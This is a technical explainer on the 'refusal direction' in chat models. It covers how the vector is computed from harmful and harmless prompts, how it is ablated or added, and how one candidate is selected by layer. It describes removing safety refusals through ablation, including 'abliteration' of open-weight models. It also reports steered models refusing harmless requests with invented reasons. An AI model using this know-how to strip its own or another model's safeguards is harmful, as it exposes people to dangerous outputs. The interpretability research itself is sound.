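# The layer at which the refusal direction emerges in language models, and how that direction is selected

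## What a refusal direction is and how it is tested

A refusal direction is a vector inside a chat model that strongly affects whether the model refuses a request. Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. For example, they usually decline to write a phishing email. While a chat model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and in many models one pattern in these numbers is associated with refusal. If researchers erase this pattern, the model mostly stops refusing harmful requests, and if they add it, the model also refuses harmless ones.

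*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a direction in 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. These models process a prompt in a series of layers (32 in some of the smaller ones, 80 in the largest), and the refusal direction researchers select often comes from a layer near the middle. Whether refusal is also determined at that layer depends on what "at that layer" means. Following one prompt through the layers helps explain why.

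### From a request to the first word of the reply

One test request in the 2024 paper asks for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. Llama-3 8B Instruct, a 32-layer chat model from Meta, begins its reply with "I cannot".

Before a request reaches the model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of extra tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that the model needs these markers because it still only continues a sequence of tokens and has no separate channel for the user. Templates differ between models, even between two chat models built on the same base model, and a model that receives the wrong markers performs much worse.

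The post-instruction tokens are the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Llama-3 has five: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break. Researchers count token positions backwards from the reply, so the line break is at position -1 and the end-of-turn marker is at -5. These tokens are the same whatever the user asked, and they come after the whole request, which makes them a convenient place to compare prompts.

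Each token, template tokens included, then gets its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. Every layer then adds to it twice. First comes attention, which brings in information from the same token and from earlier ones. Then comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. For the token at position i:

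after attention: x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

after the MLP: new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Neither of these two lines overwrites the old vector, so the residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of everything that the earlier layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats this view as basic to the field. (The survey leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, and so do the formulas here.) *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) draws the consequence that matters most for refusal, which is that whatever a component adds at one layer travels on to all later layers, where other components can use, transform or amplify it. A later component can also cancel it by adding the opposite vector. A signal that is easy to see at layer 20 may therefore have entered the stream at layer 8.

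After the last layer, the model converts the vector at position -1 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the defamation request, the most probable token is "I". The software appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again to produce the next one, generating the refusal one token at a time.

### A property as a direction

The residual stream of GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model, holds 1,600 numbers per token, so each activation is a point in 1,600-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow in that space. Many researchers work on the assumption that a property of the text, such as its sentiment or language, often corresponds to an arrow, and that the property is stronger the further an activation lies along it. No single number has to represent the property. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it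 as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list many counterexamples.

The projection of an activation x onto the refusal direction measures how far x lies along that direction. If r̂ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the refusal direction, the projection is r̂ᵀx, the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, with three entries instead of thousands, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (5, 0, 2), the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3.

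A projection only shows that a property and an activation are correlated. A model's activations could separate harmful from harmless prompts along some direction without that separation affecting the reply. Researchers test whether the direction affects the reply by changing the activation and observing what the model does.

### Removing a direction and adding one

Directional ablation sets the projection to zero and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

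x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

In the example, r̂ᵀx is 3, so the formula subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0) from (5, 0, 2) and leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2). The projection of the new vector onto r̂ is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The third number is unchanged because the third component of r̂ is 0. Arditi and colleagues apply the formula at every layer and every token position, before and after attention. If they applied it at only one layer, a later layer could add the component back.

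Activation addition goes the other way:

x′ = x + r

When r is added to an activation, its length matters as well as its direction. For example, r = (2.4, 3.2, 0) points the same way as r̂ but has length 4. Adding it to a harmless prompt's activation of (1, 0.5, 2), whose projection onto r̂ is 1, gives (3.4, 3.7, 2), whose projection is 5. In the refusal experiments, r is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, so adding it shifts a harmless prompt's activation by the distance between the two means. Arditi and colleagues add r at all token positions but only at the layer it came from, and the residual stream carries it to later layers.

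Researchers were already using the technique in 2023, and Arditi and colleagues report that some had tried it on refusal that year. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector from two prompts by subtracting the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love". Adding that vector made a model continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

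*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post that the refusal group published in 2024 ahead of its paper, explains why the group ran both tests. The group had first tried to trace refusal component by component, but got only a rough outline of a circuit and little insight. It then guessed that many different harmful requests all lead to one intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal. A direction that passed only the injection test might be one of several independent routes to refusal.

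### The 2024 result

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate vectors, selected one, and ran both tests with it on held-out prompts.

The ablation test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories of harm. A refusal score checked each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, classified the reply as safe or unsafe. Without intervention the models refused nearly every instruction, and ablation reduced refusals in all of them. In Llama-3 8B the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the share of safe replies from 0.97 to 0.15. The two final numbers differ partly because a model can decline to do harm without using a stock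 phrase. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a larger Llama-3 model under ablation explained that there is none.

The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. Models that had answered such requests refused them once the direction was added, sometimes giving invented reasons. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that information about yoga could be dangerous.

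Follow-up checks suggest that ablation does not work simply by damaging the model or by blocking the particular words with which refusals begin. With the direction removed, Llama-3 8B scored 65.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.8 without the change, although its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 3.4 points. The altered model also repeated a refusal sentence word for word when asked, even though it had stopped producing refusals in response to harmful requests.

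Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. This holds for the harmful requests they tested, but later work has narrowed the claim. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the ablation with a direction from layer 11 of its model and cut refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also studied non-safety refusals, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. They found clearly different directions for different kinds of refusal. Adding any of these directions raised refusals in much the same way, but removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the non-safety kinds. The refusal direction is best understood as the one that controls safety refusals, and the model may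 use other mechanisms for those as well.

The refusal direction is named for what happens when researchers intervene on it, but Arditi and colleagues say its meaning is unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept that people have a word for. Their caution was reasonable because the vector comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) has since found a harmfulness direction that behaves differently from the refusal direction. People have also used the 2024 finding to remove refusals from open-weight models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* described this practice, commonly called abliteration, in October 2026.

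### Four meanings of "the layer"

"The layer of the refusal direction" can mean at least four things, which do not all refer to the same layer in Llama-3 8B. Researchers often use the phrase as if there were only one such layer.

The source layer is the layer whose activations the researchers averaged to get the vector. In the 2024 paper, the source layer for Llama-3 8B is layer 12, counting from 0, and the activations come from the end-of-turn marker.

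The intervention layers are the layers at which an experimenter removes or adds the vector. Ablation removed the vector at all 32 layers, even though it came from one, while addition inserted it only at layer 12. The best place to intervene can also depend on the test. Joad and colleagues, using the same model, chose a layer-12 direction for ablation but layer 16 for addition. Some vectors work well at layers where one would not expect to find a decision. Turner and colleagues found that a vector for the topic of weddings had an effect at the very first layer of GPT-2-XL, peaked at layer 6 and then weakened.

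The layers that write the refusal direction are those whose attention or MLP outputs add it to the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues read activations at the start of a layer, so their layer-12 vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of layers 0 to 11, with nothing from layer 12 itself. To find which components write the direction, they projected each component's output onto it in the smallest Qwen model and identified the eight attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) that contributed most. On harmful requests, these heads attended mainly to the tokens of the request. When the researchers appended a nonsense string that gets the model to comply, the heads attended to the string instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction shrank.

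The decision layer is the depth by which the outcome is settled, after which the remaining layers turn what is already in the stream into a refusal. This is probably what most people mean when they ask where a model decides to refuse, but neither of the 2024 tests measures it. Ablation acts on every layer at once, so it cannot single out any of them. Addition at layer 12 shows that the layers from 12 onward can turn the vector into a refusal, but not when they do so on an ordinary harmful prompt. The group wrote in its forum post that it was still unknown how the model computes the direction from harmful text and how it turns the direction into the words of a refusal. Barez and colleagues, using refusal as their example, argue that measuring the projection layer by layer helps locate information about refusal, and that intervening tests whether this information has an influence, but that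 neither necessarily reveals the whole mechanism. There may be no single decision layer if different requests are settled at different depths.

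## What the difference in means measures at each layer and token

The layer-12 vector from Llama-3 8B was one of 160 that Arditi and colleagues computed for that model, one for each combination of layer and post-instruction token. At layer l and token position i, they averaged the activations over N harmful prompts, did the same for the harmless prompts, and subtracted:

μᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(t), summed over the harmful prompts t

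νᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(t), summed over the harmless prompts t

rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = μᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ − νᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Here xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(t) is the activation for prompt t at the start of layer l, and rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the difference in means. For Llama-3 8B, the grid has 5 × 32 = 160 candidate directions. Llama-3 70B has the same template and 80 layers, so its grid has 400.

The subtraction cancels whatever is the same on average in both sets. For example, part of the activation at position -5 reflects that the token is an end-of-turn marker, and this part cancels because every prompt has that marker.

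The direction of r is the direction in which the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them. Neither measures how cleanly the two sets separate, because an average leaves out the spread. If the means are 4 apart, the sets are easy to distinguish when each stays within 1 of its mean, but hard to distinguish when the prompts scatter over a distance of 20.

Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the differences add up in the same way:

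rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + (difference in mean attention output at layer l) + (difference in mean MLP output at layer l)

A candidate is therefore the sum of the average differences between what the earlier layers added for the two sets. In Llama-3, the five layer-0 candidates are zero vectors because a template token's activation at the start of layer 0 is just its embedding, which is the same whatever the user asked. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any later difference at these positions must have entered through attention.

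### What the choice of prompts adds to the vector

The original experiment computed the means from 128 training prompts per class and scored the candidate directions on 32 validation prompts per class. The harmful training prompts came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca.

The difference in means reflects every average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, including topic and phrasing as well as harmfulness. A sample of the harmful prompts includes requests for a computer virus, a phishing scam and a way to break into a secured location, while the harmless sample includes a grammar exercise, a Memorial Day speech and a question about how much people should sleep.

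An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the problem. Suppose the first number tracks refusal and the second tracks how much the request is about computers. If the harmful prompts have a mean of (3, 1) and the harmless prompts have a mean of (1, 0), the difference is (2, 1). Adding this vector makes refusal more likely, but it also makes the prompt look more like one about computers. If the harmless prompts are also about computers, such as questions about protecting one from viruses, their mean becomes (1, 1) and the difference becomes (2, 0), which has no topic component.

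Researchers compare such vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposite. The contaminated vector (2, 1) and the clean vector (2, 0) have a similarity of 0.89. A contaminated vector can be this close to the clean one and still have side effects when ablated. For example, if a harmless prompt has the activation (0, 2), with a topic component but no refusal component, ablating (2, 1) turns it into (−0.8, 1.6), which changes its refusal coordinate from 0 to −0.8.

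Matching the two sets of prompts removes only the differences that researchers think of. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof for a refusal direction and leave it to others to find the best way to extract it.

### Why researchers use means instead of a trained probe

A linear probe computes a score βᵀx + α from an activation x, and training sets the weights β so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. The weights also form a direction, so they could replace the difference in means. But each Llama-3 8B activation has 4,096 numbers and the training set has 256 prompts, so in general infinitely many choices of β separate the two sets perfectly.

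Some probe directions that separate the harmful and harmless sets would be bad choices for an intervention. In the example with means (3, 1) and (1, 0), a probe with weights (−1, 3) and no offset separates the two means, giving the harmful mean a score of 0 and the harmless mean a score of −1. But adding (−1, 3) to an activation lowers its refusal coordinate. Training can produce weights like these when refusal and topic rise and fall together within each set.

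In 2023, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI proved that the difference in means avoids this failure under fairly weak assumptions. The proof allows for slightly wrong labels, since researchers may label prompts by their own idea of harm while the model relies on a related concept, which it computes with some unknown linear score βᵀx + α. The proof assumes only that this score would predict the researchers' labels better than a constant guess.

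It follows that βᵀr is positive, so adding r always raises the model's score. Suppose instead that βᵀr were zero or negative. Then the model's average score would be no higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. With the usual convex loss functions, replacing every score with the average for its set cannot increase the loss, and in this case neither can replacing both averages with the overall average. The result is a constant guess, so the original score was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

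Other directions lack this guarantee. The assumption fixes the sign of β's component along r but doesn't constrain the component at right angles to r. If an edit points even slightly away from r, some possible β would make it push the model's score the wrong way by an arbitrarily large amount. The difference in means is worst-case optimal in this sense. The proof covers edits that add a vector, and EleutherAI later showed a similar result for erasing a concept.

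The optimality theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect, not a minimum size. It assumes that the model extracts the concept linearly from its activations. It does not identify the concept, so a vector that mixes refusal with topic equally satisfies the theorem. Editing the activations can also affect anything else the model extracts from them.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector and used gradient descent to find directions that reduced refusal when ablated, caused refusal when added, and had little effect on harmless prompts. Ablating these directions affected refusal about as much as ablating the difference in means, but the accompanying drop in TruthfulQA performance was 40% smaller on average.

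The theorem applies to each layer separately and does not rank the candidates, which differ widely in practice. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied the 2024 selection procedure to Qwen 2.5 7B, only one candidate in the grid both induced refusal and kept side effects below the limit.

### Harmful or refused

In the 2024 experiment, the model refused almost all harmful prompts and answered almost all harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues strengthened this correlation in their validation and test sets by dropping harmful prompts that the model would probably answer and harmless prompts that it would probably refuse. The resulting contrast is strong, but it cannot separate a representation of harm from a representation of refusal.

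Models do make mistakes in both directions, and researchers can use these to hold one of the two properties constant:

| Sets compared | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful and answered harmless | Harmfulness and refusal | Neither |
| Refused harmful and answered harmful | Refusal | Harmfulness |
| Refused harmless and answered harmless | Refusal | Harmlessness |
| Refused harmful and refused harmless | Harmfulness | Refusal |

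Joad and colleagues computed these contrasts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The standard contrast in the first row gave a very stable vector. Vectors computed from 100 random samples of 32 prompts per class had an average cosine of 0.96 with the vector computed from almost 20,000 prompts. The standard vector's cosine with the refusal contrast was only about 0.5 among harmful prompts and about 0.1 among harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues conclude that the standard vector is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and is not a general axis of refusal.

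This is good evidence that the usual recipe captures a lot besides refusal, at least at that layer and token. The size of the gap is less certain. When the reference vector came from XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, the two cosines rose to about 0.7 and 0.4. The "same" column in the table is also only approximately right. Harmful prompts that get an answer are probably milder or better disguised than those that get a refusal, and harmless prompts that get a refusal often sound alarming, like a question about how to annihilate bed bugs. A contrast by outcome can therefore still contain some harmfulness. (Later work has separated a harmfulness direction from refusal by other means.)

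### A direction for each kind of non-compliance

The 2024 experiment also put all refusals into one class, although refusing to help with a burglary differs in purpose from declining to describe a childhood the model never had. Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories from four datasets. The categories include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, requests for things the model cannot do, and "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person. They computed each direction from 32 prompts in one category and 32 harmless prompts. All categories except the one from XSTest used the same pool of harmless prompts, so differences between their directions come from the non-compliance prompts.

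In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were the closest pair. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Sampling noise cannot explain the spread, because directions computed from repeated samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99.

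Subtracting the same harmless mean from two category means produces some similarity by itself, so the middling values are not strong evidence of a common refusal component either. For example, if the two category means and the harmless mean are all equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two difference vectors meet at 60 degrees. Their cosine is then 0.5, whether or not the categories have anything else in common.

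Different topics might explain the clusters, so Joad and colleagues labelled the subject of every prompt. Each of the 11 categories covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all of them. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite another kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions and used them on 50 harmful prompts. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited such limits rose from 6 to 26. Three rewrites towards safety had smaller effects, raising safety-style refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two other rewrites had no effect. They infer that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The results rule out topic as the whole explanation, but "mainly" seems too strong when only one of the six rewrites had a large effect.

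Despite these differences, adding the directions had similar effects. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the models refused half of each without intervention. Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones when any of the 11 directions was added at high strength. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob.

At that strength, however, the model refuses almost everything, so the test can show little difference between the directions. At a moderate strength, Gemma's refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 38% with three of the directions to 82% with the one for professional advice. Qwen 7B had an exception, since the direction for incomplete requests left its refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 50%.

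The choice of direction also affected how refusals were worded. Gemma's refusals all cited its nature or limits when the humanizing direction was added, and safety or ethics when the direction for inappropriate topics was added. A model with the incomplete-request direction added was asked how to steal money from an old lady and replied that it could not understand the question.

The ablation results are less clear. On a pool of harmful and other non-compliance prompts that Gemma normally refuses, ablating any single-category direction removed at most 14% of refusals. Ablating directions computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 46% on average, which Joad and colleagues take as a sign of a shared core. (Their main table gives 81%, which their appendix lists for a different selection of prompts.) But in Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, the mixture directions did no better on average than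 the best single-category direction.

Which prompts were chosen within a category mattered at least as much. Directions computed from two different sets of 32 non-compliance prompts, both from WildGuardMix, removed 2% and 76% of Gemma's refusals. A weak ablation result may therefore be due more to the prompts used to compute the direction than to how the model represents that kind of refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

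The evidence so far concerns different kinds of refusal, but safety refusals alone also seem to involve more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues extended their gradient search from single vectors to whole regions of activation space. They looked for N basis vectors at right angles to one another, b₁ to b_N, such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

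works as a refusal direction. Such a region is called a concept cone. With N = 2 it is the quarter-plane between two perpendicular arrows, and any arrow between them should affect refusal as well. The λs cannot be negative because a reversed basis vector might work against refusal.

They tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

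Several directions can each control refusal without having separate mechanisms. Orthogonal directions have separate projections at one layer, but later layers are nonlinear and can link them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. Ablating either direction also made the model's activations point less along the other in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer under study. They found several directions that approximately passed and still affected refusal, although each additional one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating all of them together had a larger effect than ablating fewer, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means. Ablating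 several difference-in-means vectors from different layers worked no better than ablating one. These vectors thus seem to be versions of much the same direction, as one would expect when activations are running totals across layers, and searching more layers would not have revealed the other directions.

Gradient descent could find vectors that control the model without playing any part in its normal processing. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that would weaken one of the independent directions when added to a harmful prompt, and they found some. Ordinary input can therefore affect that direction, though this does not show that the model relies on it for typical requests. The directions may also be less distinct than they could be, because all the searches used the same target replies, which the group had generated with the difference in means. Using a different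 method, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) also found several refusal directions. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, they replaced the single harmful mean with several local averages and obtained directions that were closely related.

One well-chosen vector was enough to change most safety refusals in the 2024 models, so the phrase "a single direction" accurately describes how refusal can be controlled. It is misleading about how the models represent refusal, because that vector is not unique and its content depends on the prompts used to compute the two means.

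## How one direction is selected from the candidates

The ablation and addition tests use a single vector, so researchers must first choose one from a grid of candidates, which differ widely in how well they control refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. Each candidate took 96 runs of the model, with 32 runs each for the harmful prompts with the candidate ablated, the harmless prompts with it added, and the harmless prompts with it ablated. The 160 candidates from Llama-3 8B therefore required 15,360 runs. The group looked only at the probabilities for the first token of the reply, because generating full replies of up to 512 tokens would have been far slower. The search still took about an hour for the largest models.

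### Measuring refusal from one token

Chat models open most of their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-3 usually begins with "I cannot", and the Qwen models in the 2024 experiment begin with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For each model family, Arditi and colleagues listed the tokens that start these phrases. The list contains only "I" for Gemma, Yi, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and "I" and "As" for Qwen. The probabilities of the listed tokens at position -1 add up to an estimate of the probability of refusal:

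P_refusal = Σ pₜ, summed over the refusal tokens t

The refusal metric is the logarithm of the corresponding odds:

refusal metric = log(P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal))

The metric is 0 when P_refusal is 0.5, positive when refusal is more likely than not, and negative when it is less likely. Log-odds spread out the probabilities close to 0 and 1. For example, 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by only about 0.01, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

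The first token of a reply is a good indicator of whether the model is refusing. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests and spreads probability more evenly across tokens on harmless ones. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using tens of thousands of replies to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1 8B, "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies. In Qwen3 8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies.

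These figures make the metric look somewhat better than it is. Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they would have counted a refusal in unusual words as an answer. The models also refused few of the questions, so even a small false-alarm rate matters. According to the published counts, about 13% of the Llama replies that opened with "I" were not refusals, compared with about 40% for Qwen. The 2024 validation sets were easier, because half the prompts were clearly harmful and the group had already dropped prompts on which the metric had the wrong sign.

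### Three scores and a rule

The ablation score is the mean refusal metric on the harmful validation prompts while the candidate is ablated. A strongly negative score means the model has become unlikely to open with a refusal. The induction score is the mean refusal metric on the harmless prompts after the candidate is added, and a high score means the model has become likely to refuse.

The KL score measures side effects. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the same tokens:

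KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmless request with "Here" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time. If ablation changes the split to 70 and 30, the divergence is about 0.03. If it changes the split to 50 and 50, the divergence is about 0.2. The KL score is the divergence at position -1 between the model with and without ablation, averaged over the harmless validation prompts.

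Arditi and colleagues then selected the candidate with the lowest ablation score among those that met all of these conditions:

- The induction score is above 0.
- The KL score is below 0.1.
- The source layer is below 0.8 times the number of layers.

In Llama-3 8B, the selected direction had an ablation score of −9.7, an induction score of 7.7 and a KL score of 0.06. A log-odds of −9.7 corresponds to a roughly 1 in 17,000 chance that the reply opens with "I", and 7.7 corresponds to a chance above 99.9%.

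### The reasons for the conditions

The induction condition removes candidates that cannot cause refusal. Ablating a vector can reduce refusal even if the vector does not represent refusal. For example, it might carry information the model needs to detect that a request is harmful. Adding such a vector to the model's activations on a harmless question about yoga would not necessarily make the model refuse.

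The KL condition is necessary because a low ablation score does not distinguish an answer from nonsense. A model that has stopped producing language will rarely begin with "I", so its output counts as compliance. When Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, applied directional ablation to the recurrent model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, it replied with a string of digits and word fragments. A candidate that does this kind of damage would probably also change the replies to harmless prompts, which would raise its KL score.

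The depth condition rules out late-layer candidates, which might change only how a refusal begins. After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary token by comparing the final residual stream vector with a fixed direction for that token, its unembedding direction. The further the vector lies along the direction for "I", the more likely the reply is to begin with "I". A candidate from a late layer may point mostly along that direction, since by then the model is preparing to produce its next token. Ablating the candidate would make "I" unlikely without affecting whatever led the model to refuse, so the model might still refuse, beginning with "Unfortunately" instead.

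The three scores would not expose a candidate that only changes the probability of "I". Removing it lowers that probability, which looks like less refusal, and adding it does the opposite. Its KL score would also be small, because harmless replies rarely begin with "I". To avoid such candidates, the group excluded the last fifth of the layers. The direction selected for Llama-3 8B does not seem to be of this kind, since the model could still repeat a refusal sentence after that direction was removed.

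*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows what a direction for opening words can look like. It studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a question because it does not know the answer. At layer 28 of Qwen3 1.7B, the ten tokens that scored highest on a probe's direction for these refusals were all versions of "as", and the first different token was "there", another common opening. The difference in means picked up topic as well as opening words, so a late candidate in the 2024 grid might be only partly a direction for opening words. It is unknown whether the safety direction behaves the same way.

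The 80% cut-off is a rule of thumb, and Arditi and colleagues say that their method relies on several heuristics. Directions for opening words could begin at an earlier layer in some models than in others.

### A worked example

Consider an invented model with 32 layers and four candidates. Since 0.8 × 32 = 25.6, the depth condition allows layers 0 to 25.

| Candidate | Source layer | Ablation score | Induction score | KL score | Result |
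|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0.02 | Fails the induction condition |
| B | 12 | −9 | 7 | 0.06 | Selected |
| C | 20 | −10 | 3 | 0.15 | Fails the KL condition |
| D | 28 | −12 | 5 | 0.05 | Fails the depth condition |

The researchers select B even though C and D have lower ablation scores. With a KL limit of 0.2, they would have selected C, at layer 20. With no depth limit and the KL limit still at 0.1, they would have selected D, at layer 28. The model is the same in all three cases, so the selected layer partly depends on the thresholds.

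The differences between the ablation scores of B, C and D also matter less than they seem to. Scores of −9, −10 and −12 correspond to chances of about 1 in 8,000, 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 163,000 that the reply opens with a refusal token. All three chances are practically zero, but the rule always ranks the candidate with the lowest score first.

Averaging log-odds can favour the worse candidate. Suppose that ablating one candidate lowers the log-odds of refusal to −12 on 28 of the 32 harmful prompts and leaves them at +3 on the other four. Its mean of −10.1 ranks it ahead of a candidate that brings all 32 prompts to −9, although the model would probably still refuse four prompts with the first candidate ablated and none with the second.

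Some of the selected directions only narrowly met the criteria. In Llama-3 70B, the selected direction had an induction score of only 0.126, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%. A different sample of 32 harmless prompts could easily have put the score below 0 and led to the selection of another direction, possibly from another layer. The KL scores for Gemma 7B and Llama-2 13B were 0.091 and 0.092, just under the limit. These two directions worked well in later tests, but it would be a mistake to read much into the exact layers they came from.

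### Why the ablation score does not locate refusal

Ablation acts at every layer, so a candidate's source layer only determines which vector the researchers erase. If the same vector appeared at layers 12 and 20, both copies would get the same ablation and KL scores. A low ablation score for a candidate from layer 12 therefore shows that refusal depends on activity along that vector somewhere in the model, but not necessarily at layer 12.

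The induction score is different because researchers add the candidate only at its source layer. A vector from layer 12 might cause refusal when added at layer 12 but do nothing at layer 25, where few layers remain to act on it. But the selection rule only checks whether the induction score passes a threshold, so a candidate with a score of 7 has no advantage over one with a score of 0.2.

The score used to rank the candidates therefore gives no information about location. The induction score does depend on where researchers add the vector, but it also depends on the vector itself, and both change from one candidate to the next. If a layer-12 candidate induces refusal better than a layer-20 candidate, this could be because its vector is cleaner or because layer 12 is a better place to intervene.

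### What first-token scoring misses

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) proposed a different selection method in *COSMIC*, partly because they distrusted scores based on a reply's opening words. Such scores misclassify helpful replies that begin with "I can do that!" and refusals that begin with "Here's why I cannot help".

In longer replies, the first token can also indicate a refusal when the rest of the reply is harmful. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, Qwen 72B under ablation began by stating that, as an AI, it could not provide scripts for illegal activities, then outlined how to break into a facility. In the opposite case, Gemma 7B did not refuse a request for a tutorial on making a bomb, but the main ingredients in its recipe were baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt.

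Different kinds of refusal can also begin with the same word. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two sets of internal features in Gemma 2 9B that induced refusals in different styles. With the first set active, the model warned that learning Spanish was potentially dangerous, and with the second it replied that as a language model it could not personally learn anything. Both replies begin with "I", so an induction score would not distinguish them. The first set caused refusals on only 8 of 50 ordinary questions, and the second on only 7.

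A larger vocabulary helps only a little. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares eight refusal tokens, including "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", with eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". It also repeats the measurement with 16 control vocabularies of the same size to check that an effect is specific to refusal, a useful control that the 2024 metric lacks. But "I" is still on the refusal list and "Here" on the compliance list, so the two openings that worried Siu and colleagues would still produce misleading scores.

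The format of the prompt also affects the refusal score. Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.1 8B mostly refuses in open-ended form and presented them as multiple choice. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to about 0.05. The metric is right here, because the model does answer, but researchers who change the format of their validation prompts may still select a different direction.

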